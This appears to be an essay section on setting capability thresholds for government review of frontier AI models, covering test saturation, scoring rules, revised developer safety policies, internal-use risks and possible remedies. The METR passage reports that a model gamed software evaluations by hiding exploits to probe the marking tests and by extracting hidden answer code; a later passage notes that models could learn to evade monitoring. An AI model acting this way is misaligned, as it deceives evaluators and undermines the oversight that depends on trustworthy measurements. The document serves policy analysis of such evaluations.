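Open-weight models are catching up with closed models, at least in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If biology followed the same pattern, a developer whose model crossed a threshold could wait about half a year and then argue that its model added nothing to what people could already download.

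### When the test stops giving a clear answer

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer separate them. Anthropic (2026) described the effect on its biological threshold when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

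A review trigger based on a saturated test flags every new model. An institute with limited staff would then have to choose which ones to review by some method other than the threshold.

Scores can also depend on how testers treat odd behaviour, such as cheating. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

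METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

If governments had agreed to review any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have required review under either of the other two rules but not under METR's usual one. Even under the usual rule, the interval includes 24 hours.

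How to score cheating depends on the danger the threshold covers. Cheating should count as failure for a threshold about automating research, since the model hasn't done the research. But for a threshold about hacking, gaining access to hidden test files is some evidence of hacking ability. Officials would need to choose the rule before testing starts, or a developer could argue for whichever rule suited its result. They would also need to agree on the instructions, because METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

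METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This was probably the best judgment available, but it relied on the developer's own figures. OpenAI could also have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

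METR's task set also has too few hard tasks, which a better scoring rule wouldn't have fixed. Only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. One more success or failure on those five changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. A 24-hour threshold would therefore fall in a range that METR can barely measure, and longer tasks take a lot of expert time to build and to calibrate against people.

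### When developers rewrite the rule

Anthropic's biological threshold for people with a basic technical background changed little in version 3.0. The main difference is that it no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The biggest change was to the duty attached to the thresholds. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. As GovAI's analysis explains, version 3.0 drops that commitment. It keeps the existing protections, but it only recommends, for the whole industry, security strong enough to stop theft by a state.

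Anthropic also dropped the lower of its two thresholds for AI research capability. That threshold was for a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Version 3.0 of its policy keeps only the higher one, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, which it defines as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic had promised to make a case, at the lower threshold, that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, but it no longer commits to making one.

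Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is competition. It argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that governments have moved slowly and that one company may not be able to achieve the strictest protections. It cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

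GovAI describes another reason, more relevant to governments. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have required very costly protections or a pause. A government that attaches a heavy penalty to crossing its threshold would give every developer the same incentive.

The policy had mentioned competitors from the start. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in 2024, allowed it to lower its protections if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 starts from a lower level of protection and adds more if other companies do the same or if Anthropic has a clear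 lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections where the costs are comparable, so competition can raise the standard as well as lower it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That last condition raises the same problem as a moving baseline, because a second dangerous model may seem to add little risk once a competitor has released one.

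OpenAI had also changed its levels. Under the 2023 version of its framework, o1-preview and o1-mini reached Medium in biology because they could help experts plan how to produce known threats, as METR recounts in its comparison of company policies. The 2025 version has only High and Critical levels, so a model with the same ability would now cross no threshold. The change makes the framework simpler, and a Medium result may not have required much of OpenAI anyway, but the public has lost an early sign that a model is getting closer to High.

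Critics of Anthropic's change mostly object that the company had led people to expect a firmer commitment. A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on other companies adopting similar ones, and called the move to a conditional policy "massive". The 2024 clause was public, which weakens this objection somewhat. But Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment, and GovAI notes that the company failed to correct people who thought the pause was binding.

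Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI at first disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy but came to accept it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break under pressure. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic will explain every three to six months why it went ahead with a model. But they don't think that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would alarm people as much as a pause would, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding any transparency. They argue that a company that believes only collective action can work should push harder for regulation.

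That reply seems right, because a duty that applies to every developer in a country removes the argument about domestic competition, which no company policy can do. Governments could still make the argument about foreign rivals, so a shared threshold needs its own rule on what a government may do when a country outside the agreement ignores the threshold.

Companies also tighten their rules. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to demand stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These changes are welcome, but companies can relax their practice as quickly as they tighten it.

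### When the danger comes before release

In its October 2026 post on technical best practice, AISI argued that models had improved faster than some of the methods for overseeing them and limiting the harm they could do, especially because risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". This is significant because the institute was built largely around testing models shortly before release.

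Developers use their best models for weeks or months before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If a 30-day review of such a model ended on launch day, staff would have used the model for at least 12 days before testing began. In that time, an employee could misuse it, someone could steal it, or the model could do harm while working on its own. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* also lists these three dangers.

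Governments could tie a review to training, to internal use or to release.

| Event that starts the review | What testers can examine | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** passes a set amount of computation, or a partly trained model reaches a set score | Security, containment and early versions of the model | Abilities that appear later, and small models below the compute threshold |
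| **Internal use** begins, when staff or AI agents start doing practical work with the model | A working model, its permissions, and the company's monitoring | Incidents during training, and customer safeguards that don't exist yet |
| **Release** approaches | The final model and its safeguards | Theft, misuse and accidents before the review |

The best time for a review depends on the danger. In the running example, the company's model helps novices with a known biological weapon, and most novices can't use it until release. A review just before release would still address much of the risk if the company protects the weights from theft in the meantime. That review would be far too late for a model that can attack computer networks by itself, because such a model may do so during a test.

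OpenAI's framework already makes a similar distinction. A model at the High level needs security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Governments could do the same by tying the lower threshold to release and the higher one to internal use.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. An outside institute could attach its own checks to these existing stages, although OpenAI would still decide when a model had reached the next one.

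Reviewing a model earlier, before internal use, delays the developer's own research as well as its sales, and a developer that tests many versions could need many reviews. Outside reviewers would also need much more access. METR explains that if future models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they might have learned to evade monitoring, and that a traditional pre-deployment test can't rule this out because it doesn't give testers the deep access to internal systems they need.

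GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would assess the company continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have a clear way to escalate concerns. The heads of some frontier companies have committed to hosting such evaluators. Embedding evaluators would handle the timing problem better than any single review, but those who spend months inside a company may come to see its risks as the company does. British and Japanese officials would also find embedding harder to arrange than a test through an external connection, since the leading developers are American.

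California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now require developers to plan for risks from internal use, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Britain has no equivalent, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment among the ten gaps it identifies.

### Keeping a threshold usable

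Fixing the baseline date directly addresses the problem shown by the five releases in the table, but its drawbacks grow with time. By 2030, researchers comparing a new model with the tools of 2023 will struggle to find science graduates who haven't learned some of their science from a chatbot. The institutes would also have to keep working copies of the 2023 models, which developers may have withdrawn. And once one model has crossed the threshold, nearly every later model will cross it too, so officials will need a higher threshold to decide which models deserve the most attention.

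The EU's code of practice sensibly requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, as METR's comparison shows. But a level that nobody has seen is hard to describe. Anthropic left its own higher levels largely undefined because it could not specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. Governments could limit the work by defining only the next level, and doing so before a model reaches the current one.

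A safety margin means setting the trigger below the level of ability that worries officials. It works well for gaps between tests. If each release adds 20% and an institute can test only every second one, a trigger at 1.25 times the original success rate will catch a model before its untested successor passes 1.5 times. A lower trigger also leads to more reviews of models that turn out to be harmless. But a margin can't make up for imprecise measurement. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 24 times its lowest, so a margin wide enough to cover that range would turn a 24-hour threshold into a one-hour threshold. A margin also can't correct for a moving baseline, because the trigger moves with it.

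Retesting a model at set intervals catches what users and developers learn to do with it after release. Six months is probably the longest reasonable interval, given how quickly open models are catching up, but every retest takes staff away from testing new models. Retesting can't help much if the developer has published the weights, since nobody can recall them.

The institutes could also use retests to replace a test that is becoming too easy without moving the threshold. They would run the old and new tests on the same models, then set the new pass mark so that it flags the same models as the old one. They have to do this before the old test saturates, because once every model passes it, its results can't show where to set the new pass mark.

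Using several tests for one threshold protects against a fault in any one of them, such as a leaked answer or a disputed scoring rule. It also takes more time, and someone has to decide beforehand what happens when the results conflict. Adding tests helps less with saturation, because similar tests tend to saturate together, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did. A mixture of quick tests and slow trials is better, because the quick tests can start a review and the trials can later show that a threshold was too strict.

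Versioned definitions are the easiest remedy. Anthropic lists the versions of its policy with their dates and, for many of them, a marked-up copy of the changes. A statement that a model is "below the threshold" means little unless the reader knows which version the company used, and the policy's changelog records four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. But publishing a change does not prevent a bad one. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped the pause commitment and has not restored it.

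Governments could go further by applying both the old and new versions to the same models and publishing any results that differ. They could also bar a revision from taking effect while a model it would help is under review. Even the secret American benchmark could have a public version number and a note on whether the latest change made it stricter.

The most ambitious remedy is for ministers to approve a stable limit on risk and let scientists replace the tests used to check it. In the invented example, the limit would be 50 added deaths a year for all models since the baseline date. When a test saturates, the institutes can choose another without reopening the political question of how much risk is acceptable. But nobody can reliably convert a test score into expected deaths, so an institute under pressure could keep the limit and quietly change the conversion. The institutes would therefore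 have to publish the conversion, or at least show it to one another.

Experts may not want the limit to be entirely fixed. Of five statements about revision in the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents seem to have least supported keeping a risk threshold the same as systems become more capable, and most supported standardising how to verify a threshold. There are good reasons to revise a limit, such as better vaccines or new intelligence about attackers, but a developer's launch date is not one of them.

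None of these remedies makes the review start earlier, so governments would still have to choose the stage at which it starts. They would also need a procedure for changing the threshold. For example, any of the three institutes could tighten a test immediately, but the change would last six months at most unless the others agreed to keep it. Loosening a test would require prior public notice and the consent of all three governments. This procedure would keep some unnecessary reviews going for longer, but it would prevent a government under pressure from one developer from loosening the shared threshold by itself.
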